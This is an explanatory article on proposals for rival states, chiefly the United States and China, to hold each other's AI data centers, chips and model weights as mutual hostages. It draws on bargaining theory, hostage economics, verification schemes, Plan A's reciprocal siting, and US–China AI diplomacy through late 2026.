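# Joint custody of AI compute and models as mutual hostages between rival states

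## Why rival states might put AI facilities under shared control

Joint custody of AI is a proposed arrangement in which two rival states share physical or technical control over the machines or models behind their most advanced AI. In one version, the United States would place many of its AI data centers where China could switch them off or destroy them, and China would place its own where the United States could do the same. A 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, takes roughly this form. Neither government would have to rely on the other's word, because if one broke an agreement about how to develop AI, the other could take away something it badly wants to keep.

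An exposed data center may also tempt a rival to capture or bomb it. Joint custody makes sense only if each government's fear of losing the facilities outweighs its temptation to seize or attack the other's.

### Chips, training and weights

"Compute" usually means the specialized chips that do the calculations behind AI and the data centers that house them. A data center for the most advanced work holds many thousands of these chips and draws as much electricity as a city, so it is hard to hide and slow to replace.

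Training produces a model by using chips to process an enormous body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large training run takes weeks or months. The final numbers are called the model weights. They fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model, though running it on a large scale also takes a lot of compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today.

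### The commitment problem

Two rival states that both fear an AI race may be unable to rely on a promise to slow down, because each could gain by breaking it. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem.

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that roughly agree on who would win should prefer to divide whatever they are quarrelling over without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fight anyway, and puts most weight on two answers. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reason to misrepresent what they know. The second is that states cannot always commit themselves to keep a bargain, because no authority stands above them to enforce it. (Fearon found a third answer, that some stakes cannot be divided, less compelling.) He put preventive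 war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, under the second answer. On his account, such a war happens because the rising state cannot commit itself to leave its new power unused, and its growing power would not be enough to cause the war on its own.

In a hypothetical example, states A and B dispute something worth 100 to each. The winner of a war would take all of it, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. A is about to gain a large lead in AI.

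| | Today | After A gains its lead |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 50% | 90% |
| What A can expect from fighting | 40 | 80 |
| What B can expect from fighting | 40 | 0 |

Today the two states could agree to give A 55 and B 45, which is better for both than war. But once A has its lead, it can get 80 by fighting, so it has no reason to accept 55. B can foresee this. A's promise of 45 is worth at most 20 to B, and perhaps nothing, while fighting today is worth 40. So B fights, and together the two states lose the 20 that a deal would have saved. A may have been sincere when it made the offer, but B has to worry about A's government in a few years, which will have better options than the present one.

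If the coming shift in power is small, A can compensate B in advance with things A cannot later take back. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that one mechanism underlies three seemingly different kinds of conflict: preventive war, preemptive attack by a side that gains from striking first, and fights over assets that themselves bring future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis. In each, power will shift so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot offer enough today to compensate the other. AI chips look much like Powell's third case, because a treaty that fixes how many chips each country may own also fixes how strong each will be when they negotiate the next one.

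The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI. It concludes that private information and, even more, the commitment problem create a significant risk of preemptive war in the period before one state builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Power could shift abruptly in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then widen when it would normally close. Economic growth takes decades to move one country past another, which leaves time for many small adjustments that an intelligence explosion might not allow.

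This argument holds only if B believes that a lead in AI will give A power over it, sees this coming, and can act against it without unbearable losses. Nuclear weapons make the last condition much harder to meet. If each side's losses from war in the example rise from 10 to 45, B can expect only 5 from fighting today, so it does better to wait as long as it thinks A will leave it more than 5. On those numbers, a full-scale preventive war between nuclear powers looks unlikely.

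B could also act early in less drastic ways, such as sabotaging a data center or attacking it through its networks. Or B could refuse to slow down its own AI program because it considers A's promise to slow down worthless. That refusal requires no aggression, and it is probably the most common way the commitment problem would cause harm. Each side suspects the other of planning to defect, meaning to break the agreement openly or secretly to gain a lead, so neither signs.

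### Hostages, bonds and inspections

B can believe A's promise if A would lose enough by breaking it, even after A's lead arrives. Suppose A would lose assets worth 50 to it on the day it broke the deal. Even if it then took the entire 100, it would finish with 50, while keeping the promise gives it 55. B can therefore accept the deal, and nobody fights.

The arrangement works only if B can still inflict the loss after A has become stronger. Gold in B's own vault meets that condition, but a data center on A's soil that B can reach only with missiles may not, if A's lead in AI also brings better missile defenses.

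A borrowed car can illustrate the terms used for such arrangements. Ben borrows Anna's car for a week and gives her his family's only photo album so that she will trust him to return it. She may burn the album if he doesn't bring the car back. The album is a hostage, an asset that its giver values and that the other side can destroy or withhold if the giver breaks a promise. Ben is the giver and Anna is the holder. If the album is kept at the house of a friend, Carla, and Anna has a key, then Carla is in the position of a host state, the state on whose territory a facility stands. Carla may have no stake in the bargain, but if Anna burned the album, the fire would be in Carla's house.

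Ben could instead leave $500 in cash, which Anna keeps if he breaks his word. This is a bond, a stake that the giver loses if he breaks the agreement, often to the injured side. The bond would compensate Anna for her trouble, but it also gives her a reason to claim a dent that isn't there. Ben's photo album gives her no such reason, because it is of no use to her. A working data center is more like the cash than the album, because whoever captures it can use it. This seizure value is one of several things that decide whether an asset makes a good hostage. Between rival states, the arrangement would normally run in both directions, with each state giving its own facilities as hostages and holding the other's.

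Unlike the album or the cash, data centers are the means by which a state would break an agreement on AI. If B destroys A's data centers, it punishes A and also slows or stops the program that was going to raise A's chance of winning to 90 percent. This is the best reason to stake AI facilities rather than gold, but it holds only while A's program depends on the exposed machines. If A has copied its weights to a hidden site with enough chips to carry on, B can still punish A but can no longer halt the program.

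Inspection works differently from holding hostages, although proposals often combine the two. An inspector who counts chips or examines records can reveal that A has broken the agreement, but cannot punish A for it. The value of the discovery depends on when it comes and what B can do next. If B learns of the breach while the two sides still have even odds of winning a war, it can make a credible threat to act. If B learns of it after the balance has shifted, it can only confirm that it has lost. A hostage gives B a way to punish A but no information about when to do so, and if B acts on a false alarm, B has itself broken the agreement.

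### Where matters stand in December 2026

No frontier AI facility has been publicly reported to be under joint American and Chinese control. The two governments have been discussing AI since the spring and have mostly agreed to continue the talks.

The current round began with President Trump's state visit to Beijing on May 13 to 15, the first by an American president in nine years according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two sides agreed there to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Expectations were modest. Previewing the talks in July, Li (*US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, 2026) thought tangible agreements mattered less than the fact that both governments were coming to treat AI as strategic infrastructure that needed tighter state control.

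The most concrete result came from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on September 23 to 25. The official list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has one item on AI, which sets up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The list does not mention shared facilities or limits on compute. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

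The White House announced the same dialogue and channel, and said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." The term in the Chinese list is still "AI." Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel is weaker than inspection because it carries only what each government chooses to report about itself.

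American officials have also insisted on limits to AI cooperation with China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," according to Stan. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that on September 29, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would handicap American companies. Joint custody would require far more cooperation than Trump was rejecting.

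Some reports of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, suggest a bigger step than the evidence supports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI safety. It relies on an NBC interview in which Trump said the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but conceded that "we didn't get into the definition." The Chinese readout, carried by Guangming Online as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), records no AI agreement. In it, Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

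The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's words in the Chinese readout are compatible with that, but they are one leader's appeal and do not record a joint commitment. Even on Bessent's account, the understanding covers the military use of AI and does not limit how either country develops it.

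*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent had also said before the summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government appears to have since announced that the November exchange took place.

Meanwhile, chip policy is moving away from shared exposure. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. American rules could already cut those companies off from the machines they rented, a crude and one-sided form of the leverage that joint custody would make mutual. Using that leverage also weakens it, since a customer who has already lost access has little more to fear. Bessent said that Chinese buyers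 were placing few orders even for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under license, because China is trying to build its own supply. Relying less on foreign chips would leave China less vulnerable to US threats to withhold them.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed import duties and the tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting. The truce runs out on January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

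## Choosing what to share and what promise it backs

Before two governments share any chips, they have to settle what each is promising, because different promises call for different arrangements. If the United States promises not to train any model above a certain size, China will want to be able to punish a breach as well as detect one. If the United States promises only to report truthfully what its data centers have been running, China may benefit more from a few hundred chips that both sides trust, used to check the reports, than from the power to destroy a million chips.

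The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 backs neither promise. Researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements since 2023. Useful points of comparison are what each side puts at risk, who could switch it off or carry it away, and what the owner has to do to keep it.

### One project in place of a race

One way to end a race to develop advanced AI is to allow only one developer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution permitted to do this work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere else, fund the consortium together and share the benefits, while companies could go on making narrower systems. The proposal does not address how governments might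 come to agree on the ban. MAGIC matters today mainly as a forerunner of later designs.

Under such a scheme, each member's stake is its share in the project. A member that secretly trained its own model would risk being expelled and losing access to the best AI in the world. That would be a heavy loss for most countries, but a country that hosts the data centers might lose nothing. If the United States, China and eight other countries jointly owned ten data centers, six of them in Texas, the United States could leave and keep those six, and probably a copy of the latest model, even if all nine other members objected. If no country hosted more than two, the United States would lose at least eight by leaving. The American officials who proposed internationally owned atomic plants in 1946 faced the same difficulty.

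William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has worked out a more detailed project. He modeled it on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and other, mostly Western, countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would have more votes than any other member but could not make the biggest decisions alone. The rules on where the data centers are located and how members hold the weights matter at least as much as the votes. An outvoted member can ignore the result if it has all the machines and a usable copy of the model, but this is harder if the machines are in several countries and the weights are encrypted, with the means of decrypting them divided among members.

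The founding members of MacAskill's project would be the United States and other democracies, so it would bind them to each other but give neither the United States nor China a hold over the other. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a separate satellite network in 1971.

### Pooling among allies

Several other proposals that look like joint custody are also partnerships among allies. Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI favored a US-led partnership of governments and companies. An Oxford blueprint from the same year would have a group of countries pool money, chips and talent to develop advanced AI together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made an economic case for a coalition, arguing that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. In its financial model, construction speed matters more than anything else a country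 can influence. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American facility less than a one-year delay.

Pooling can still create hostages among the allies. If a third of the coalition's chips are in Canada, Canada has some leverage over the United States, which might reassure Canadians who fear that their neighbor will keep the benefits. But China has contributed nothing and holds none of the coalition's assets, so the arrangement cannot make American and Chinese promises to each other more believable. It may even worsen the commitment problem, because a successful allied project will widen its members' lead.

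Belfield considered a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Trump's refusal in September to work with Xi on governing AI, and the tighter chip controls of November, support the claim that it isn't feasible. The two governments are arguing over whether one may rent the other's machines, so they are a long way from running a laboratory together.

Whether such a project is desirable depends largely on what happens to the knowledge it produces. Engineers who build a frontier model together learn how to build the next one, and neither government can take that knowledge back if the partnership fails. The United States, which is ahead, would permanently give up part of its lead in exchange for a promise that China could break later. A joint laboratory would also give partial control of a very powerful technology to a government that many Americans regard as the main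 danger, and many Chinese would say the same about Washington.

The argument for including China is that a deal without it leaves out the country whose behavior worries Americans most. In *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that China could accept an agreement with the United States because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. That argument depends on Chinese leaders seeing the race as he does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months, and argues that a country that leads in batteries, robots and electricity is unlikely to accept such an invasive deal to close that gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, conceded in reply that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more.

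There may be no terms that both states would accept. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes the view that China might agree to equality in AI but never to a deal that locked in American superiority. Mowshowitz suspects that if this is right, even a very cooperative American government could not sign without getting a lot in return. He counters that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until shortly before the signing.

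Belfield's objection is strongest against a shared laboratory. Two rivals could instead keep their own companies and engineers and share only the means of checking or stopping each other's machines.

### A data center for checking the other side's work

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in their work on verifying international agreements about AI, describe a much smaller shared facility, which the two sides would use only to re-run samples of work each had already done elsewhere. Suppose the United States has promised not to train above a limit, and China wants to check what a declared American data center did last month. The check could go as follows.

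1. While the data center works, it keeps a record of the code, the data and the state of the model at regular intervals. The United States gives China a short digital fingerprint of each part of the record. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents, but the United States can't change the record afterwards without the change showing.
2. China picks some short stretches of the month at random.
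3. The United States delivers the records for those stretches to the joint data center, which runs the same calculations again.
4. If the results match, the record for those stretches is probably true. If they don't, the United States has some explaining to do.

The shared facility can be small because a modest sample catches most cheating large enough to be useful. If a fraction *f* of the stretches of the record is false and China checks *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1 percent of the record is false, 300 checks will find a false stretch about 95 percent of the time. If 0.1 percent is false, they will find one only 26 percent of the time, but a secret program using 0.1 percent of a data center's work would be small. Chips that the United States never declared are a bigger problem, because they have no record to sample.

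The two governments would also have to trust the hardware in the joint data center. If the chips are American designs, China may suspect a hidden function that approves false American records or leaks Chinese ones. Chinese chips would raise the same suspicion in Washington. The sides could buy chips at random from commercial stock and take some apart. They could also run each sample on both countries' chips and compare the results. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies, and a clever cheat might keep its changes small enough to pass. The joint data center needs no connection to the outside world, and inspectors from both sides could watch what goes in and out.

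The most valuable things in the facility would be fragments of code and model weights, kept there only briefly, so either government could wreck it without hurting the other very much. Because the facility provides evidence, it suits a promise of truthful reporting. A state that wants to punish a false report would need some other means of doing so.

### Vulnerability without a treaty

The threat of sabotage by rivals is one possible source of punishment that already exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They think the leading AI powers are already roughly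 in this position, because data centers are much easier to damage than to protect.

Their recommendations are meant to keep the threat credible and limit the harm. Governments would make clear in advance which acts would bring which responses, which strategists call an escalation ladder. They would build large AI facilities far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see more of what goes on inside, so that fear of the unknown would not provoke a strike.

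Under MAIM, the hostages are each country's data centers on its own soil. A rival can damage them but has almost no chance of capturing them, so they have little seizure value. No state has to sign an agreement, which makes MAIM the easiest of these designs to adopt but leaves the promise vague. A state that wants to stay safe has to guess how fast it can advance its AI program before its rival calls it a bid for dominance. Carrying out the threat openly would also mean attacking a nuclear power on its own territory, and a government might hesitate until its rival's lead became decisive.

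A 2026 proposal known as MSADS keeps the deliberate vulnerability and adds an international body for compute, which could reduce the vagueness. If inspectors from many countries counted the chips and reported on large training runs, a government considering sabotage would not have to rely only on its own spies, and other governments could more easily tell a punishment from an ordinary attack. The body alone could not make a strike on American or Chinese soil less dangerous.

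### Plan A's hostages in other countries

The AI Futures Project's plan moves the targets abroad and makes them part of an agreement. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published it in July as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario. They recommend the plan but put the chance that something like it will happen at only 5 to 20 percent. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

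As Alexander explains it, the deal starts with the chips. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new ones, which is feasible because only a few companies design chips and a few factories make them. Inspectors trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for the power that large data centers use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 percent. The chips they find and all new ones go into data centers that both sides can audit, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to get ready. The group calculates that a secret program using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

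Companies in both countries keep developing AI under a shared ceiling on model capability. The governments raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making more powerful systems safe. Frontier developers must publish their research methods, but not their model weights. Each government regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them.

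Even if everyone keeps to these rules, the deal creates a new danger because chip factories keep working during the slowdown. Kokotajlo expects the world could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute by the time an agreement collapsed, so the race would restart much faster than before. Alexander takes the risk of collapse seriously because arms control agreements have a poor record. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years after it took effect.

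Plan A proposes making the growth in compute reversible. Data centers built after the deal would have kill switches controlled by the rival, or would be in third countries where the rival could easily destroy them, or both. American companies would build in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build in Canada, next to the United States. China could then destroy American data centers without attacking American territory, and perhaps without killing anyone if the staff had time to leave. A kill switch can also be designed so that chips stop unless the rival keeps sending them permission to run. Plan A calls the result mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

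Suppose each country has 100 units of compute at the time of the deal and adds 900 in the host countries by 2035. The United States then breaks the agreement. China destroys the 900 American units in Mongolia, the United States destroys the 900 Chinese units in Canada, and each is back to 100. The United States has lost nine-tenths of the machines it would have used to race, so it has less to gain from breaking the deal, apart from what the lost machines cost. In the first months after signing, though, there are hardly any new data centers to lose, so the deal depends almost entirely on inspections.

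Destroying the new chips would not fully restore the situation of 2029. Both countries would still know everything their researchers had learned since then, and any surviving copies of the newer models could run on the old chips. The AI Futures Project would therefore rather see progress come from more compute than from better algorithms, though it accepts that some progress in algorithms is unavoidable because research on making AI safe tends to produce it. Publishing the methods also raises the same objection as a joint laboratory, that American companies would be giving their rivals knowledge that no kill switch could recover. The project accepts this because open research makes cheating easier to see and a runaway lead less likely.

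The host countries might also object. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography when they are sovereign states. One critic Mowshowitz quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country, especially if Canada was chosen because it is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if the economics worked out. But the Carnegie Endowment's numbers suggest that the economics depend on speed, and Mongolia has little spare electricity. If building there took two years longer than building in Texas, cheap land would not make up for the delay.

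### What would the threat enforce?

Plan A describes the means of destruction in much more detail than the offenses that would justify using them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* illustrates this with an episode from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work, which frightens American regulators but not Chinese ones. The American president calls Xi, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to ban the technique if the United States does the same.

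The essay objects to Plan A because an agreement should narrow what the parties can fight about. World Trade Organization rules, for example, are supposed to let a weaker country win a dispute that it would lose in a contest of strength. Under Plan A, the two leaders would have the same quarrel as before, but each could also wreck a growing part of the other's economy. A procedure for settling disputes would also be hard to agree on, since a rule that favored Washington would put off Beijing, and neither would gladly give other countries the deciding vote.

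Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He also argued that open research plus MACD would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. That may be true, but governments might still refuse to sign. A hostage makes a particular promise believable only if both sides can tell when someone has broken it. If the terms are vague, China could threaten the data centers in Mongolia over anything it disliked, including a dispute about Taiwan, and American officials would know that before they agreed to build there.

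A more modest version might reserve destruction for a short list of clear violations, such as hiding chips or expelling inspectors. Negotiators would handle disagreements about which research is too dangerous, and could slow or suspend work at particular sites. The hostages would then back a promise to stay under inspection, without settling the harder question of which research to allow.

MACD has one advantage over a central authority that can cut off anyone it likes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observes in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints that MACD would let a handful of actors bring on a "global compute winter" but would not let them shut out their enemies while exempting themselves. A government that destroys its rival's data centers can expect to lose its own. This protection weakens if one economy depends far more on AI than the other, because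 the less dependent state may find the exchange attractive.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying a large share of the world's AI chips instead of holding them hostage, along with the factories and equipment that make them. By his estimate, if the agreement then broke down, it would take 10 to 20 years before anyone could build frontier AI again. Kokotajlo replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. His main worry was that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, insignificant in a world full of data centers, could become decisive once those were gone. Governments would also have to give up most of the economic benefits that might persuade them to sign.

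### Matching the arrangement to the promise

| Arrangement | What is at risk | Who can disable it | Who can seize it | Promise it can back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project with a monopoly | Each member's share of the chips, weights and benefits | The members together, if their votes control the machines | The host states | To train frontier models only inside the project |
| Project among allies | The allies' chips and money | The allies | The allies that host it | To share costs and benefits with one another; it backs no promise between rivals |
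| Joint data center for re-running samples | A few chips and brief access to secret material | Either side | Whoever hosts it, for little gain | To report truthfully what declared chips have done |
| Home data centers open to sabotage | Each state's own AI program | The rival, by cyberattack or missile | Almost nobody except the owner | An unwritten undertaking not to seek dominance |
| Plan A's reciprocal siting | Data centers built after the deal | The rival, by kill switch or attack | The host state, or a rival that invades | To stay within agreed limits as compute grows |

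Truthful reporting is the natural first promise for two governments that distrust each other and have agreed on little. A joint data center for checking samples would be cheap, and the governments would lose little by closing it if the deal failed. It would also be useful under almost any later agreement. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest of the plan.

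A limit on training also needs a penalty, because the gain from breaking it could be enormous. Reciprocal siting suits such a limit best if the two sides expect to build most of their compute after signing. If they have already built most of it at home, new data centers in Mongolia and Canada would be too small a stake, and the governments would need to move existing chips or put switches on them. If the negotiations fail, the remaining deterrent is the threat of sabotage against data centers at home. That threat may discourage the most reckless projects, but it would enforce a precise limit poorly, since even a well-founded accusation could lead to war.

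A promise to share control over the most advanced AI calls for a joint project, because punishment, however severe, doesn't give the weaker party a say in what gets built. The weaker party should check where the compute is located and what the rules on model weights are before considering its voting share.

None of these arrangements does much to back a promise about how a country will use a model it already has. Training takes far more chips than running a limited number of copies, so an army could keep using a finished model on a few thousand hidden machines after losing its large data centers. The understanding on human involvement in military operations that Bessent described is such a promise. Holding data centers hostage might increase the penalty for breaking it, but inspectors could watch every large data center in both countries and still not know whether either country was keeping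 the promise.

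## Checking whether chips, sites and weights work as hostages

Even an expensive data center within a rival's reach may do little to make its owner keep a promise, because the owner may have a spare or the rival may want the machines more than it wants the promise kept. Hostage arrangements had both problems long before computers existed, and economists have worked out fairly exact conditions under which a hostage works despite them.

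### Agreements without a court

In 58 BC the Helvetii and the Sequani, two peoples of Gaul, exchanged hostages to secure promises that no court could have enforced. *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* recounts that the Helvetii promised to cross Sequani land without doing harm, and the Sequani promised to let them pass. Outsiders may also take an interest in such arrangements, as Julius Caesar did when he used this one as a pretext for intervening outside his own province.

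Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), applied the practice of exchanging hostages to nuclear weapons. He suggested that two governments desperate enough to avoid destroying each other could move to the same island and occupy alternate blocks of its city. Or every American five-year-old could go to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. Schelling thought this would rule out an American nuclear attack, but he was not sure the Russians would be convinced.

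Two states can exchange hostages without moving anyone. Missiles put a country's whole population within its enemy's reach, so Schelling regarded a stable balance of terror as an exchange of "all conceivable hostages." Data centers exposed to sabotage under MAIM are hostages in the same way.

*Contract Law and the State of Nature* (Kronman, 1985) distinguishes four devices for people who cannot rely on courts: hostages, collateral, hand-tying and union. A party ties its hands by giving up the ability to break its promise. Destroying the world's AI chips, as one commenter on Plan A proposed, would tie both sides' hands. Union means merging the parties' interests, as a joint AI laboratory might. Collateral, unlike a hostage, is valuable to both sides. Parisi (2017), a reference work on law and economics, reserves the word "hostage" for something of little or no value to the holder. By that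 definition, an ordinary AI chip is collateral.

In 1986, Beth and Robert Yarbrough applied the economics of hostages to trade agreements between states. Governments that sign such agreements are in much the same position as the Helvetii.

### What the hostage is worth to its holder

Oliver Williamson argues in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that companies also create hostages. His book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) includes a model showing why it matters whether the holder has any use for the hostage.

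In the model, a supplier must buy equipment useful only for one customer's order, which the customer may cancel. Suppose the equipment costs 10 and filling the order costs another 20. By the delivery date, the goods could be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. The supplier charges just enough to break even on average. The customer can put up a hostage that it values at 10 and loses if it cancels. With these numbers, Williamson's equations give the following results.

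| Hostage | Price | Chance that the customer cancels | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 36% | 20.8 |
| Worth 10 to the customer and nothing to the supplier | 33.0 | 23% | 19.7 |
| Worth 10 to each | 30.0 | 20% | 22.0 |

Without a hostage, the customer cancels whenever the goods are worth less than 35.5 to it, even though they are worth making at any value above 20. A hostage that both sides value prevents these wasteful cancellations. If the customer cancels, the supplier can recover the cost of its equipment from the hostage, so it can charge less, and the customer then cancels only when the goods aren't worth making. A hostage that is useless to the supplier also discourages cancellation, but it leaves the customer slightly worse off than having no hostage, because the customer sometimes has a good reason to cancel and then loses the hostage without anyone benefiting.

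Williamson objects to using cash as a hostage, although it otherwise looks ideal, because a supplier that can keep the cash has a reason to provoke a cancellation. The supplier might withhold information the customer needs, do the bare minimum or seize on a technicality. So if a king cherishes two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage, Williamson advises him to send the ugly one, because the enemy court will have less reason to find an excuse for keeping her.

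Williamson gave this advice for cases where the hostage only has to show that its giver is reliable. When the holder also needs compensation for a broken deal, a hostage that it values is better. China would want compensation if the United States broke a promise, but the United States would fear that China might invent a breach to collect it. That risk is greater when the terms are vague, as they are in Plan A.

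### Four tests

Anyone choosing hostages for an AI agreement can put four tests to each asset.

1. The giver values the asset, and the holder knows it.
2. The holder gains little by keeping it.
3. The holder can destroy or withhold it.
4. The giver cannot quickly replace or recover it.

**The giver values it.** *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the minimum value. If the giver gets *R* by keeping its promise and *T* by breaking it, a hostage worth *K* to the giver is sufficient only if *K* > *T* − *R*. In the earlier example, state A gets 55 by keeping the deal and could take 100 by breaking it, so the hostage has to be worth more than 45 to A. Even a precious hostage can be worth too little. In a Norse myth, the god Tyr puts his hand in the mouth of the wolf Fenris as a pledge that the gods will untie the wolf after a test of strength. The gods presumably value the hand,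 but they value keeping the wolf captive more, so they leave it tied up and Tyr loses his hand.

The holder also has to believe that the giver values the hostage. In Schelling's example, a king who sends his daughter as a hostage may be unable to convince his enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. A data center's value is easier to judge, since chips have prices and inspectors can see whether the machines are busy. A hall of idle, five-year-old chips would be a poor hostage because the giver would have little reason to value it.

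**The holder should gain little by keeping the hostage.** Williamson thought the danger of a false accusation was greatest when the holder could use the hostage to enter the giver's business. China has its own AI companies, whose engineers could use captured chips. A host state with no AI industry might have to sell the chips or find someone else to run them.

Williamson's tests come from commerce, where a supplier has nothing to gain from burning a customer's property, but rival states can gain from each other's losses. Even if China had no use for an American data center, it might want to destroy one to slow the American AI program. Making the hostage useless to its holder doesn't remove that temptation, so fear for its own exposed data centers has to restrain China.

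**The holder can destroy or withhold it.** Schelling's missiles show that this doesn't require possession. Possession may also not be enough. *The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, tells how John Marshal gave his son William to King Stephen of England in the twelfth century to guarantee an agreement. While Stephen was away with his army, John prepared for a siege by bringing in supplies and hiring troops. Stephen came back, demanded that John surrender and threatened to kill the boy. John replied that he still had William's brother, as well as the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

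Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated the value of the hostage. Stephen also seems to have overestimated his own ruthlessness. One critic of Williamson's 1983 article makes a related objection, that the arrangement depends on whether harming the hostage will be in the holder's interest when the time comes. A state holding a rival's data center therefore needs a reason to destroy it as well as the ability.

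**The giver cannot quickly replace or recover the hostage.** John Marshal's ability to father more sons weakened King Stephen's plan to hold his son hostage at least as much as Stephen's reluctance to kill the boy did. In Canada in the 1960s and 1970s, Imperial Oil supplied its competitor Shell in the Maritime provinces, while Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. Williamson argues that companies making such swaps build larger plants than they otherwise would, so each will have costly spare capacity if the other walks away. Each company's plant therefore serves as a hostage even though the company keeps it.

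When Imperial and Shell renewed their deal in 1972, Imperial set a price penalty for unusually fast growth by Shell and generally barred it from getting supplies for the Maritimes from anyone else. A government inquiry regarded such terms as a restraint on competition. Williamson accepted that they might be, but pointed out that they could also keep both sides equally exposed. If Shell found another supplier or grew enough to build its own refinery, it would have much less to lose by leaving.

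### How hostages change behavior

Raub separates the binding, compensation and signaling effects of a hostage, using the example of an employer who is considering whether to pay for a new employee's training. If the employee agrees to repay the cost if he leaves early, he has less reason to leave (binding), and the employer would get some of her money back if he did (compensation). If he buys a house near the office instead, it would be no use to her if he left, but his willingness to buy it suggests that he isn't expecting a job offer from another city (signaling).

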